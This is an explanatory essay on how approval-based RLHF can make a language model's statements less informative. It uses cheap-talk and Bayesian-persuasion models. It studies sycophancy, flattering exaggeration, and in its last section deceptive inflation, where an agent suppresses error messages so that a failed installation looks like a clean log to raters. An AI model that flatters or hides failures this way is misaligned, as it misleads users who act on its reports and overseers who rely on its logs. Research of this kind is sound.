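# When Training for Human Approval Makes a Model's Statements Uninformative

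## Training on approval, and what it means for a statement to carry information

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, then adjust it to answer questions in ways people find useful. Part of that adjustment is based on human approval. People compare the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

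People sometimes prefer an answer that is kind or agrees with them to one that is true, and a model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the truth or sound judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that some researchers also count praise that exceeds the merits of the work as sycophancy. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led the model to validate a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

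Since the 1980s, economists have studied what a listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in what the listener does next. We can use their models to ask how far approval must diverge from truth before a language model's statements are useless as evidence, which is a more precise question than whether the model flatters.

A user writes a business plan and asks a model to score it from 0 to 1. The user will use the score to help decide whether to put their savings into the business. The *state* is the fact that the speaker knows and the listener wants to know, which here is the plan's quality, as far as the model can judge it. Suppose the model was trained on the judgements of people who liked generous scores, and it gives the plan a 0.8. The user then has to work out what that score implies about the plan's quality.

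### From approval to reward

RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions, and it has three steps.

In the first, people called raters see several answers to the same prompt and mark which are better. A *rater* is a person whose judgement of an answer helps to train the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later models followed. With the business plan, a rater might see one review that gives 0.6 and lists the weak points, and another that gives 0.8 and opens with a compliment. Lambert stresses that the answer a rater chooses is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater only preferred it to the alternatives shown, and both reviews may be wrong about the plan.

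In the second step, developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons. A reward model is a second model that gives each answer a number, r, and the numbers should predict which answers people will prefer. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. As the gap between their rewards grows, the one with the higher reward becomes more likely to be chosen. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters pick the 0.8 review over the 0.6 review three times in four, the best fit gives the 0.8 review a reward about 1.1 points higher, because the odds are three to one and e^1.1 is about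 3.

The formula has no term for the plan's actual quality, so truth affects the reward only to the extent that raters recognise and prefer it.

The third step tunes the *policy*, which is the trained model seen as a rule giving the probability of each answer to each prompt. Tuning raises the policy's average reward while keeping it near the model it started from. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training maximises

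average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ original model)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and is zero if they have not moved. The number β sets how hard training pushes toward reward. Training includes the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for what developers want. Lambert explains that if training pushes too hard, the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls.

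In the idealised case this problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

Suppose the original model gives the two reviews equally often. With β = 1, the 1.1-point gap moves the odds to three to one in favour of the generous review. With β = 2, the odds become nine to one. These odds are calculated for an invented case, and experiments are needed to measure how much preference training raises agreement in real models.

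Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several components of a model's final training. Another is training on *verifiable rewards*, where a program computes the reward by checking the answer, for example by running unit tests on code. Nobody has a program that can check a business plan at the time the user asks about it, so approval has the most influence over the answers that are hardest to check.

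### What a listener can learn from a message

A generous model can still be informative. To see why, consider a simpler case in which the plan is either sound or unsound and the model answers only yes or no.

Before asking, the user has a *prior belief*, which is the probability they assign to the plan being sound. After the answer, they have a *posterior belief*, which is the prior updated on that answer. How far the belief should move depends on the rule that produced the answer. Suppose the prior is one half, and the model answers yes to every sound plan and to half of the unsound ones. Among 100 plans, 50 of them sound, 75 get a yes. Fifty of those 75 are sound, so a yes should raise the user's belief from one half to two thirds. A no should lower it to zero, because only unsound plans get a no.

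If the model said yes only to sound plans, a yes would justify certainty that the plan is sound, whereas a model that said yes to everybody would give the listener no reason to change their belief. Economists call the second case *babbling*, in which the messages do not depend on the state of the world, so the listener ignores them.

There are two standard ways to measure what the user has gained. One is *mutual information*, the average amount, in bits, by which the message reduces uncertainty about the state. An even yes-or-no question holds one bit of uncertainty, and a fully honest answer removes all of it. The generous rule leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty after a yes and none after a no. It produces a yes three times in four, so the average reduction is 1 − 0.75 × 0.92, or about 0.31 bits.

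*Decision value* is how much a message improves the listener's choices. Suppose the user scores 1 for the right choice (launching a sound plan or dropping an unsound one) and 0 for the wrong one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, works through an example of this form. With no message the listener guesses and scores 0.5 on average, and with an honest two-word message the listener scores 1. Under the generous rule, the user launches on a yes, drops the plan on a no, and is right 75 times in 100. The decision value is therefore 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, half that of an honest message.

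With these definitions it becomes clear that truth, information and usefulness can come apart.

Suppose again that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the model's score is always exactly 0.1 too high. Every score is false, but a user who knows about the error can subtract 0.1 and recover the quality exactly. The exception is plans better than 0.9, which all get the top score of 1, so the user cannot tell them apart. Mutual information measures what a listener who understands the rule could learn, which may be more than actual users do learn.

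A statement can also be true and carry no information. "Much will depend on execution" is true of every plan, so reading it doesn't change the user's beliefs about a particular one. A score of 0.8 would be just as uninformative if the model gave it to every plan, even though it would sometimes be exactly right.

Finally, a message can be informative and still have no value for the decision. Suppose the model uses the same generous yes-or-no rule, but the user is cautious and would lose three times as much on an unsound plan as they would gain on a sound one. This user should launch only if the chance of soundness is above three quarters. A yes brings it only to two thirds, so they won't launch whatever the model answers. The decision value is therefore zero, although the message still carries 0.31 bits. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) states the general principle that information has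 no instrumental value if it does not affect one's choice.

The two measures can rank speakers in opposite orders. Suppose a plan's quality is equally likely to be any of ten levels (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95), and the user gains the quality minus 0.6 if they launch the plan and nothing if they don't.

- A blunt model only reports whether the plan is above 0.6. Its message carries 0.97 bits and is worth 0.08 to the user on average.
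- A flattering model gives exact scores to the three worst levels and the same warm review to the other seven. Its message carries 1.36 bits and is worth 0.035.

The flattering model conveys more information but less than half the value, because it is precise about plans the user would have dropped anyway and vague around 0.6, where the user's decision changes.

So a finding that training "reduces information" needs a unit. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) connects the two approaches by showing that when a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty arise from the same decision problem, the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected amount of information. Bits correspond to one particular decision problem, in which the listener's payoff is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Few people with a business plan face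 that problem, so decision value is usually the better guide for practical questions, though it has to be worked out separately for each kind of user.

### Raters and users

The people who rate a model's answers for training are often different from its *users*, who read the trained model's answers and act on them. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. Users can also be raters, because applications collect their choices by showing two answers side by side or offering a thumbs up. Developers vary in whether they train on those choices or only use them to compare models.

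In the business plan example, it matters who rates the review. A professional rater comparing two reviews of a stranger's plan has no savings at risk and never finds out whether the business survived, while the user does find out. A user who rates the review on the spot has money at stake but must judge before the outcome is known. That user also wrote the plan, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic policies when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Their reason is that a rater who shares the prompt's mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Using separate raters would reduce this effect but might not remove it, because a rater may favour the more supportive reply without sharing the user's belief.

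The split between rater and user also weakens the analogy with economics. In the standard models, a single listener hears the message and takes an action that determines the speaker's payoff. In RLHF, the rater's approval determines the reward, while the user's action may never affect training. When users learn to discount generous scores, this affects the model only if developers keep collecting feedback from those users or from raters who have become equally suspicious. The economic results apply to RLHF to the extent that raters respond as users would, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies in their sample measured how people perceive sycophantic answers.

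### What "strategic" means for a trained model

Economists call communication strategic when the speaker's messages depend on the responses they bring about. Calling a language model strategic can sound like accusing it of scheming. Batzner and colleagues raise a similar worry about "sycophancy", a term that has historically implied a human agent with a motive. They prefer a plainer label, such as "agreeableness bias", when nobody has measured human perception.

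The economic models can apply to a policy that has no motives. An *equilibrium* is a pair of rules, one for speaking and one for responding, such that neither side would do better by changing only its own rule. Training can settle at an equilibrium because, given how listeners respond, no change in the policy's outputs would earn more reward. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a training run that ends with a communication channel nobody uses has still converged, to the babbling equilibrium of the game defined by its training setup.

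In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) model the speaker as a simple learning algorithm. It keeps a running average of the payoff each message has earned in each state, and picks messages with higher averages more often. It has no model of the listener and no intention to mislead, yet it drifts toward exaggeration wherever exaggeration has earned higher payoffs.

Training may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists, and the two works disagree on this point. Garrido-Merchán holds that an informative way of communicating will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues find that when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, their algorithm never settles, and its messages remain highly informative while they keep changing. It matters a good deal which of these better describes a language model.

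### Three views of approval training

One view is that communication becomes uninformative. It treats a model's statements as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty, cannot be verified and don't commit the speaker to anything. On this view, if what earns approval differs enough from what serves the listener, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which statements carry no information. The persuasion view is that training fixes in advance what the model will output in each state, as in the economic model of *Bayesian persuasion*. On this view, the model's statements stay partly informative but obscure the truth wherever that wins the rewarded response. A third view, which rests largely on work by Calvano and colleagues, is that communication stays informative. On this view, a speaker still learning from rewards keeps revising its language and leaves both sides better off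 than any equilibrium of the cheap-talk model would.

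## The view that a wide enough gap silences communication

The view that a wide enough gap ends communication starts from the fact that readers can't keep relying on a fixed correction for exaggerated scores. Suppose approval is highest when readers believe a plan is 0.1 better than it is. If scores always run 0.1 too high, readers can learn to subtract 0.1, but then a policy that adds 0.2 gets more approval than one that adds 0.1. Once readers subtract 0.2, adding 0.3 gets more approval still. No fixed exaggeration is an equilibrium, so scores pile up at the top of the scale, where readers can't tell good plans from middling ones.

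In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed how much a speaker can communicate when its interests differ from the listener's. They found that, in equilibrium, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. As the two sides' interests move apart, the intervals become fewer and coarser, until one interval covers every possible state.

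### How bias limits the number of messages

In the standard worked version, the state θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker sees θ and sends a message, and the listener then chooses an action a. Their payoffs are

listener: −(a − θ)²

speaker: −(a − θ − b)²

The listener does best by matching the state. The speaker does best when the action is too high by b, the *bias*.

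Let θ be the business plan's quality and a the reader's estimate of it after reading the review. A bias b of 0.04 means that approval for a review of a 0.50 plan is highest when the reader's estimate is 0.54, and lower when it is 0.60. These raters' approval depends partly on the plan's true quality, and b measures how far the estimate they prefer is from that quality.

Now imagine only two possible reviews, "fair" and "strong", which leave the reader with estimates a₁ and a₂. The speaker prefers whichever estimate is closer to θ + b. Weak plans therefore get "fair", good plans get "strong", and at one boundary quality, t, the two reviews earn equal approval:

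t + b = (a₁ + a₂)/2

The reader knows the rule, so on hearing "fair" they guess the middle of the lower interval, and on hearing "strong" the middle of the upper one. Because t + b lies halfway between the two estimates, a₂ must be 2b further from t than a₁ is. A midpoint sits half an interval's length from the boundary, so the upper interval must be 4b longer than the lower one. The same reasoning applies at every boundary when there are more messages:

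length of the next interval = length of this interval + 4b

The extra length removes the speaker's incentive to exaggerate. Giving the better review to a plan just below the boundary would raise the reader's estimate higher than the speaker wants, because that review also covers so many excellent plans.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, sets out the proof that a cleverer language wouldn't help. For any two estimates that listeners form in equilibrium, the speaker is indifferent between them at some state, prefers the lower one in every state below it, and prefers the higher one in every state above it. Messages can therefore only reveal which interval the state is in. The estimates must also lie some minimum distance apart, which limits how many there can be. The theorem still stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)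 “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

To find the cap, let the first of N intervals have length ℓ. The lengths ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on must add up to 1, which gives

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since ℓ has to be positive, N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). The largest number of intervals is

N = ⌈−1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

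where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Two intervals need b below 1/4. At b = 1/4 the lower interval has shrunk to nothing, and only babbling remains.

### What the reader of a review still learns

At b = 0.04 there are four intervals, with lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. Every plan better than 0.51 gets the same top review, from which the reader estimates 0.755. From the next review down, the reader estimates 0.345. For a plan at the boundary, the speaker wants the reader to estimate 0.55, which is halfway between those two. The reader's average squared error is 0.0132, compared with 0.0833 with no review.

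At b = 0.12 there are two intervals, with lengths 0.26 and 0.74. About three plans in four get the good review, which now supports an estimate of only 0.63. Even so, having just two possible reviews cuts the squared error to 42% of what it would be with no message.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the intervals and errors for the first four biases below, and the same formulas give the rest. The last column applies to the user described earlier, who gains the plan's quality minus 0.6 by launching. A fully honest review would be worth 0.08 to this user.

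| Bias b | Intervals | Lengths | Squared error, relative to no message | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 rising to 0.263 | 4% | 0.076 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 16% | 0.076 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 32% | 0.048 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 42% | 0.022 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 73% | 0 |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.02, 0.98 | 94% | 0 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

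Communication declines gradually as b grows, and warnings about terrible plans are the last to disappear. At b = 0.24 the speaker still has two messages, but the reader learns almost nothing unless the plan is among the worst 2%. For the user in the last column, reviews stop being useful at b = 0.15, because from there on even the good review leaves an estimate no higher than 0.6. For a user who would drop only plans worse than 0.1, the review at b = 0.20 is worth as much as full honesty, because the boundary between the two messages falls exactly at 0.1.

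A bias of 1/4 is large. A reader who has no review and guesses 0.5 every time has a root-mean-square error of about 0.29. Reviews therefore become uninformative only if approval is highest when the reader's estimate is off by almost that much, which requires far more than a mild preference for flattery.

The figure of 1/4 is also specific to this set-up. Wolitzky points out that full honesty can survive a small bias when the facts come in steps, because the speaker can't shade the truth "just a bit". If quality could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, reviews could stay fully honest up to b = 1/8, and finer steps would lower that limit. A simple formula is unlikely to cover every case. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in games with finitely many states and actions, it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium leaves the listener better off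 than babbling does. This means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in general.

The speaker also loses. Its expected loss is the listener's squared error plus b². At b = 0.12, this is 0.0496 in the two-interval equilibrium, but it would be only 0.0144 if the speaker revealed everything and readers believed it. Honest reviews would earn more approval on average, but a cheap-talk speaker cannot commit to them. The persuasion view differs from the silence view on this point.

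### Babbling without bias

Babbling is an equilibrium at every value of b, including zero. If readers ignore reviews, no review earns more than another, so the policy has no reason to be informative, and readers are right to ignore uninformative reviews. Uninformative reviews therefore don't prove that approval and truth have diverged. The view that a wide enough gap silences communication depends on the stronger claim that no other equilibrium exists, which in the uniform case is true only when b is at least 1/4.

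When the bias b is below 1/4, theorists usually expect the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, both sides prefer it before the speaker learns the state. Wolitzky adds a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that a speaker with an upward bias should be able to confess to the worst possible state and be believed, since nobody with that bias would fake it. Suppose b = 0.12 and the equilibrium is babbling, so the reader estimates every plan's value at 0.5. The reviewer of a worthless plan wants the estimate to be 0.12. The reviewer therefore does better by confessing, which moves the estimate to 0, closer to 0.12 than 0.5 is. In the uniform case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals leaves a speaker in the worst state no reason to confess.

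### Approval that ignores the truth

So far raters have punished gross exaggeration. Suppose instead that they can't judge the plan at all and always prefer the higher claim. If two reviews left readers with different estimates, the more flattering one would earn more approval whether the plan was good or bad, so the policy would never give the other. Every review the policy gives must therefore leave readers with the same estimate, the one they had before reading.

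In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study speakers whose payoff depends only on what the listener does. They show that, in equilibrium, every message such a speaker sends must give the speaker the same payoff. In one of their examples, a think tank wants a lawmaker to pass a reform whatever its merits. When only one reform is under consideration, neither side does better than it would with no communication.

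This is the strongest argument that communication fails, and it best fits questions on which raters have the least evidence. But it holds only if a higher claim earns the same reward whether or not it is true, so it fails when raters catch even some exaggerations. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) explain in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that, in one dimension, the speaker and listener share an interest only because the speaker's preference depends on the true state.

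Even the strict condition fixes only the reader's estimate, so other features of their belief can change. Suppose plans are worth 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. "Middling" and "either brilliant or hopeless" both leave the estimate at 0.5, so both reviews can remain informative. Knowing which one the model gave provides 0.92 bits, which could help a user who fears ruin more than they value success. Lipnowski and Ravid show that some informative equilibrium exists whenever there are three or more states, though it may not change what the listener does.

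### Comparisons and striking verdicts

Chakraborty and Harbaugh found a much larger exception, which involves comparisons. If raters like high marks for both the team and the market in a business plan, nobody should believe a review that calls both excellent. But "the team is stronger than the market" raises the reader's estimate of the team and lowers their estimate of the market. If the opposite comparison would earn the same approval, the policy gains nothing by misstating which is stronger.

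They prove that a balanced pair of messages always exists when there are two or more dimensions and approval is continuous and does not depend on the state. Suppose the team's quality is on one axis and the market's is on the other, and the message indicates which side of a line through a central point the plan falls on. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides, so the difference in approval between the messages changes sign. Because the difference varies continuously, it is zero at some angle. This works even if raters care four times as much about the team as about the market.

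In their sales example, a seller has two products and cares only about making a sale. Each product's value to the buyer is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and so is the buyer's value from walking away. The seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by saying which product is better, and the buyer is better off too.

If approval is a weighted sum of the estimates, the speaker can reveal almost everything on all dimensions except the one along which approval rises. When raters weigh team and market equally, every credible review leaves the sum of the two estimates unchanged. A user who judges the plan by that same sum could learn a great deal about how its team and market compare, but nothing about whether to launch it. Comparative advice is more useful to someone choosing between two plans or deciding which part of one to fix.

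A second exception needs only one dimension. Lipnowski and Ravid consider a broker who earns a fee on the amount a client trades, whether buying or selling. The broker can credibly report whether the client's ideal holding is above or below the median, because both reports lead to trades of the same size. Raters with a similar preference would like a striking verdict equally whether it was positive or negative. If quality is uniformly distributed, a review that reports only "top half" or "bottom half" cuts the squared error to 25% of what it would be with no message, compared with 42% for the biased reviewer at b = 0.12. Readers can therefore be better informed when approval doesn't depend on the truth than when it partly does.

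Lipnowski and Ravid also show how a speaker can make two messages earn the same when one would otherwise earn more. Their think tank now advises on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, with even odds. It earns 2 if the second passes, 1 if the first passes and 0 if neither does. The lawmaker won't pass a reform unless at least three-quarters sure it is good. Honest recommendations fail because the think tank would always earn more by recommending the second reform. If it instead recommends the second whenever it is good and a third of the time when it isn't, the lawmaker who hears this recommendation is exactly three-quarters sure and passes the reform half the time, so both recommendations earn 1. The think tank no longer gains by falsely recommending the second reform because that recommendation has become less reliable.

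These equilibria are all fragile because they depend on exact ties. Wolitzky observes that if the speaker has slight tastes of its own, those tastes, rather than the facts, may determine the message. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that no informative equilibrium of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's kind survives slight uncertainty about the speaker's preferences. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had offered the partial defence that some influence remains if there are more dimensions than possible types of speaker, or if unexpected preferences are rare enough.

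Near-ties may matter less for a trained policy. In the idealised RLHF formula, a small difference in reward shifts the original model's odds only a little. If the original model compared teams and markets accurately, the trained policy would keep most of that accuracy when the rewards differ only slightly.

### Where the argument is open to attack

That formula also weakens the main argument, which assumes a speaker who optimises fully. Suppose the original model says yes to 90% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones, and training for approval triples the odds of a yes whether or not the plan is sound. The trained model then says yes to 96% of sound plans and 25% of unsound ones. If sound and unsound plans are equally common, the information in its answer falls from 0.53 bits to 0.45. If training pushes twice as hard, multiplying the original odds by nine, the information falls to 0.27 bits,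 and it approaches zero only as the push becomes extreme. Calvano and colleagues also challenge the assumption of full optimisation, since the learning speaker they study never settles on Crawford and Sobel's intervals.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how language models behave as the speaker. They gave eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one message. The messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information, on a normalised scale, as the best equilibrium allows, excluding one model that often broke the required format. The models mostly announced the state plus their bias, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

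This is weaker evidence against silence than it looks. The researchers only prompted the models to play the game and didn't train them on it. Their simulated listener learned to subtract the bias, and the models had no chance to respond by exaggerating more. Against such a listener, revealing everything was the better strategy. Some of the models could also produce the equilibrium. Once told how many intervals to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, so training that rewarded vagueness would have an existing ability to reinforce.

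A critic can also question whether listeners know the bias. If readers take scores at face value, they form the estimates that maximize the policy's reward, so further inflation would gain it nothing. With b = 0.12 they are off by up to 0.12, a squared error of at most 0.0144, which is less than half the 0.0352 for readers who know the bias in equilibrium. By this measure credulous readers do better than suspicious ones, because suspicion leads the speaker to be vague. Credulous readers are still at risk when overrating a plan is especially harmful. In RLHF, exaggeration and discounting also reinforce each other only if the raters grow suspicious, and they may never do so even if users do.

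Finally, cheap talk models assume that a speaker can make any claim regardless of the facts, and that nobody can check it. A review of a business plan only partly fits these assumptions. The verdict "This is a strong plan" fits them, but a reader can check within minutes whether the revenue figures add up as the review claims. The overall verdict could therefore become uninformative while the itemised remarks still inform the reader.

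## The view that approval training produces persuasion

The persuasion view assumes that training settles the model's rule for answering before any user asks a question, and that users know the rule. The model therefore can't exaggerate at any moment, as a cheap-talk speaker can. A speaker with a known rule can benefit from being partly honest, because its accurate answers make the inaccurate ones believable.

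### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out which rule serves such a speaker best. In their leading example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant, and the judge and prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the result fully and honestly.

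With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. An investigation that always uncovers the truth produces convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get a "guilty" result. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

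The evidence has zero decision value for the judge. Acquitting everybody would be right in 70 of 100 cases. With the investigation, the judge is right about all 40 acquittals and 30 of the 60 convictions, also 70 in total. The result still removes 0.28 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about guilt.

The judge ends up exactly undecided about the people convicted because the prosecutor's best investigation adds innocent defendants to that group until adding any more would stop the judge from convicting. If a "guilty" result made guilt 60% likely, for example, the prosecutor could add some more innocent defendants and still get convictions. The best investigation also never clears a guilty defendant, because that would lose a conviction.

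### Finding the best rule

The same reasoning works for other payoffs. If a listener knows the rule, some messages can raise the listener's belief only if others lower it, so the beliefs must average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, which means that any spread of beliefs with that average comes from some rule.

Let v(μ) be the speaker's expected payoff when the listener holds belief μ, and let μ₀ be the prior. The most the speaker can earn is

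V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ) v(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀

where τ(μ) is the probability that the rule leaves the listener with belief μ. To find V on a graph, draw v and stretch a string tightly over the top of it. The height of the string at the prior is V(μ₀). Economists call this *concavification*, because the string traces the lowest concave curve that never dips below v. The prosecutor's v is 0 for beliefs below one half and 1 from there on. The string climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 between those two beliefs, and at a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6.

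The shape of v therefore determines how much the speaker reveals. If v curves upward (is convex), the string touches it only at the ends, and full honesty is best for the speaker. If v curves downward (is concave), the string lies along it, and silence is best. If v is a straight line, every rule produces the same average approval. For example, if approval of a review rises in proportion to the reader's estimate of the plan, flattery can't raise average approval among readers who know the rule, because their average estimate is the same under every rule. It can when approval jumps at some threshold, or when readers don't know the rule.

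If the biased reviewer in Crawford and Sobel's model could commit, it would reveal everything, even at biases above 1/4, where cheap talk leaves only babbling. Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication, so in their model a smaller gap between approval and truth doesn't guarantee a more informative speaker.

The business plan example is the less favourable case. Half of all plans are sound, and the reader is the cautious user from before, who counts a loss three times as heavily as a gain and so launches only if a plan has at least a three-quarters chance of being sound. Suppose an answer earns approval whenever it leads this user to launch. The rule that earns the most approval is to answer yes to every sound plan and to one in three unsound plans. Of six plans, four get a yes and three of those four are sound, so the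 user launches all four. The answers carry 0.46 bits of information but give this user no net benefit, because the three gains cancel the one triple loss.

However, one policy serves many users, and the decision value is zero only for those whose threshold the rule targets. A user who cares equally about both kinds of mistake chooses correctly on five plans in six under the same rule, compared with one in two without it. The decision value for this user is 0.33, two thirds of what full honesty would provide.

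### A review that covers many facts

A real review comments on many features of a plan. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies how much a listener can gain from a committed speaker in that situation. The state is a string of n bits, each 1 or 0, like the answers to a checklist. The listener guesses every bit and scores one point for each correct guess. The AI knows the whole string and scores one point for each bit the listener guesses to be 1, whatever its true value. With a single bit that has a 30% chance of being 1, this is the same as the prosecutor's problem.

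Let R₀ be the number of bits the listener expects to get right with no message. Let R_max be the most the listener can expect under any rule that is optimal for the AI. The main theorem is

R_max ≤ (n + R₀)/2

The AI's messages therefore remove at most half of the listener's expected errors. A listener who guesses without a message gets at least half the bits right, so R_max is at most 3/2 times R₀.

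The proof depends on a trade-off between the two scores. If the AI is fully honest, the listener scores all n points and the AI scores P, the expected number of 1s. For every point the AI gains above P, the listener loses at least one. The AI's score also can't exceed M, because a listener won't guess 1 for a bit that is probably 0. If the AI reached M, the listener would score no more than R₀.

Yachbes and Tardos then describe a rule that always gets the AI at least halfway from P to M. The AI draws a second string at random from the prior and shows it with the true one, without revealing which is which. The listener considers both equally likely and, breaking ties in the AI's favour, guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1. An optimal rule does at least as well for the AI, so under it the listener can get at most halfway from R₀ to n.

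If the bits are independent, the AI can apply the prosecutor's trick to each one separately and reach M, so the listener gains nothing. The gain is also small when the bits are nearly independent. Suppose every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities. Then the listener gains at most ηn correct guesses, and R_max is at most (1 + 2η)R₀. For a checklist of six items with η = 0.05, the listener gains at most 0.3 correct guesses.

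Correlation helps the listener because an AI that obscures one fact may have to reveal others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which the AI gives the same message for the strings 100101 and 100110. A listener who hears it knows the first four bits and is unsure only of the last two. Over all the messages, the listener expects 3.9 correct guesses instead of 3.1, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The best possible universal limit is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5, but its exact value is still unknown.

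These results limit how much the listener can gain, but they don't guarantee any gain. In the six-bit example, five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1. A listener who hears nothing and breaks ties toward 1 already guesses 1 for those five, and five is the highest score any rule can give the AI. The AI therefore does as well by staying silent as it could under any other rule, and silence leaves the listener at 3.1. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the original model might break this tie, and it would favour the informative answers if the original model already gave them.

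### Raters who see only part of what the model did

So far the listener has known the speaker's rule, but many raters know much less. A model working as an agent may run hundreds of commands to complete a task, while the person judging it reads a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an early formal treatment of this problem, describes raters who see some evidence of the agent's behaviour, form a belief about what happened, and prefer whichever behaviour they believe was better. They choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but using the rewards they infer from the evidence.

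Lang and colleagues show that training then favours the policy with the highest *apparent return*, which is how good its behaviour looks to raters on average. The true return may be lower or higher. They measure overestimation and underestimation separately and define two failures, both relative to a truly optimal policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the trained policy looks better than the optimal one and that raters overestimate it more.
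- *Overjustification* means that the trained policy reduces underestimation but achieves a lower true return.

Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and would not have selected a given optimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures relative to that optimal policy. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same evidence.

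In their main example, an agent has just installed graphics drivers and can choose whether to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Stopping there returns 1. Attempting the installation with normal logging returns 11 if it works and −4 if it fails. The agent can also attempt it with an added instruction that suppresses error messages. Success then still returns 11, but a hidden failure returns −4 − r, where r is how much the rater dislikes concealment.

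A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping early. Let q be the probability that a rater who sees this log gives to a hidden failure. The log then appears to be worth

q(−4 − r) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q(5 + r)

A visible failure scores −4, so hiding failures gets more approval whenever q, the probability raters assign to a silent log concealing a failure, is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, this threshold is about 83%.

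The table applies these formulas, with r = 1, to two of the cases that Lang and colleagues simulated. In the trusting rater's case, q = 0.5 and the installation works half the time. In the suspicious rater's case, q = 0.9 and the installation works one time in ten.

| Policy | Trusting: true return | Trusting: apparent return | Suspicious: true return | Suspicious: apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
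| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

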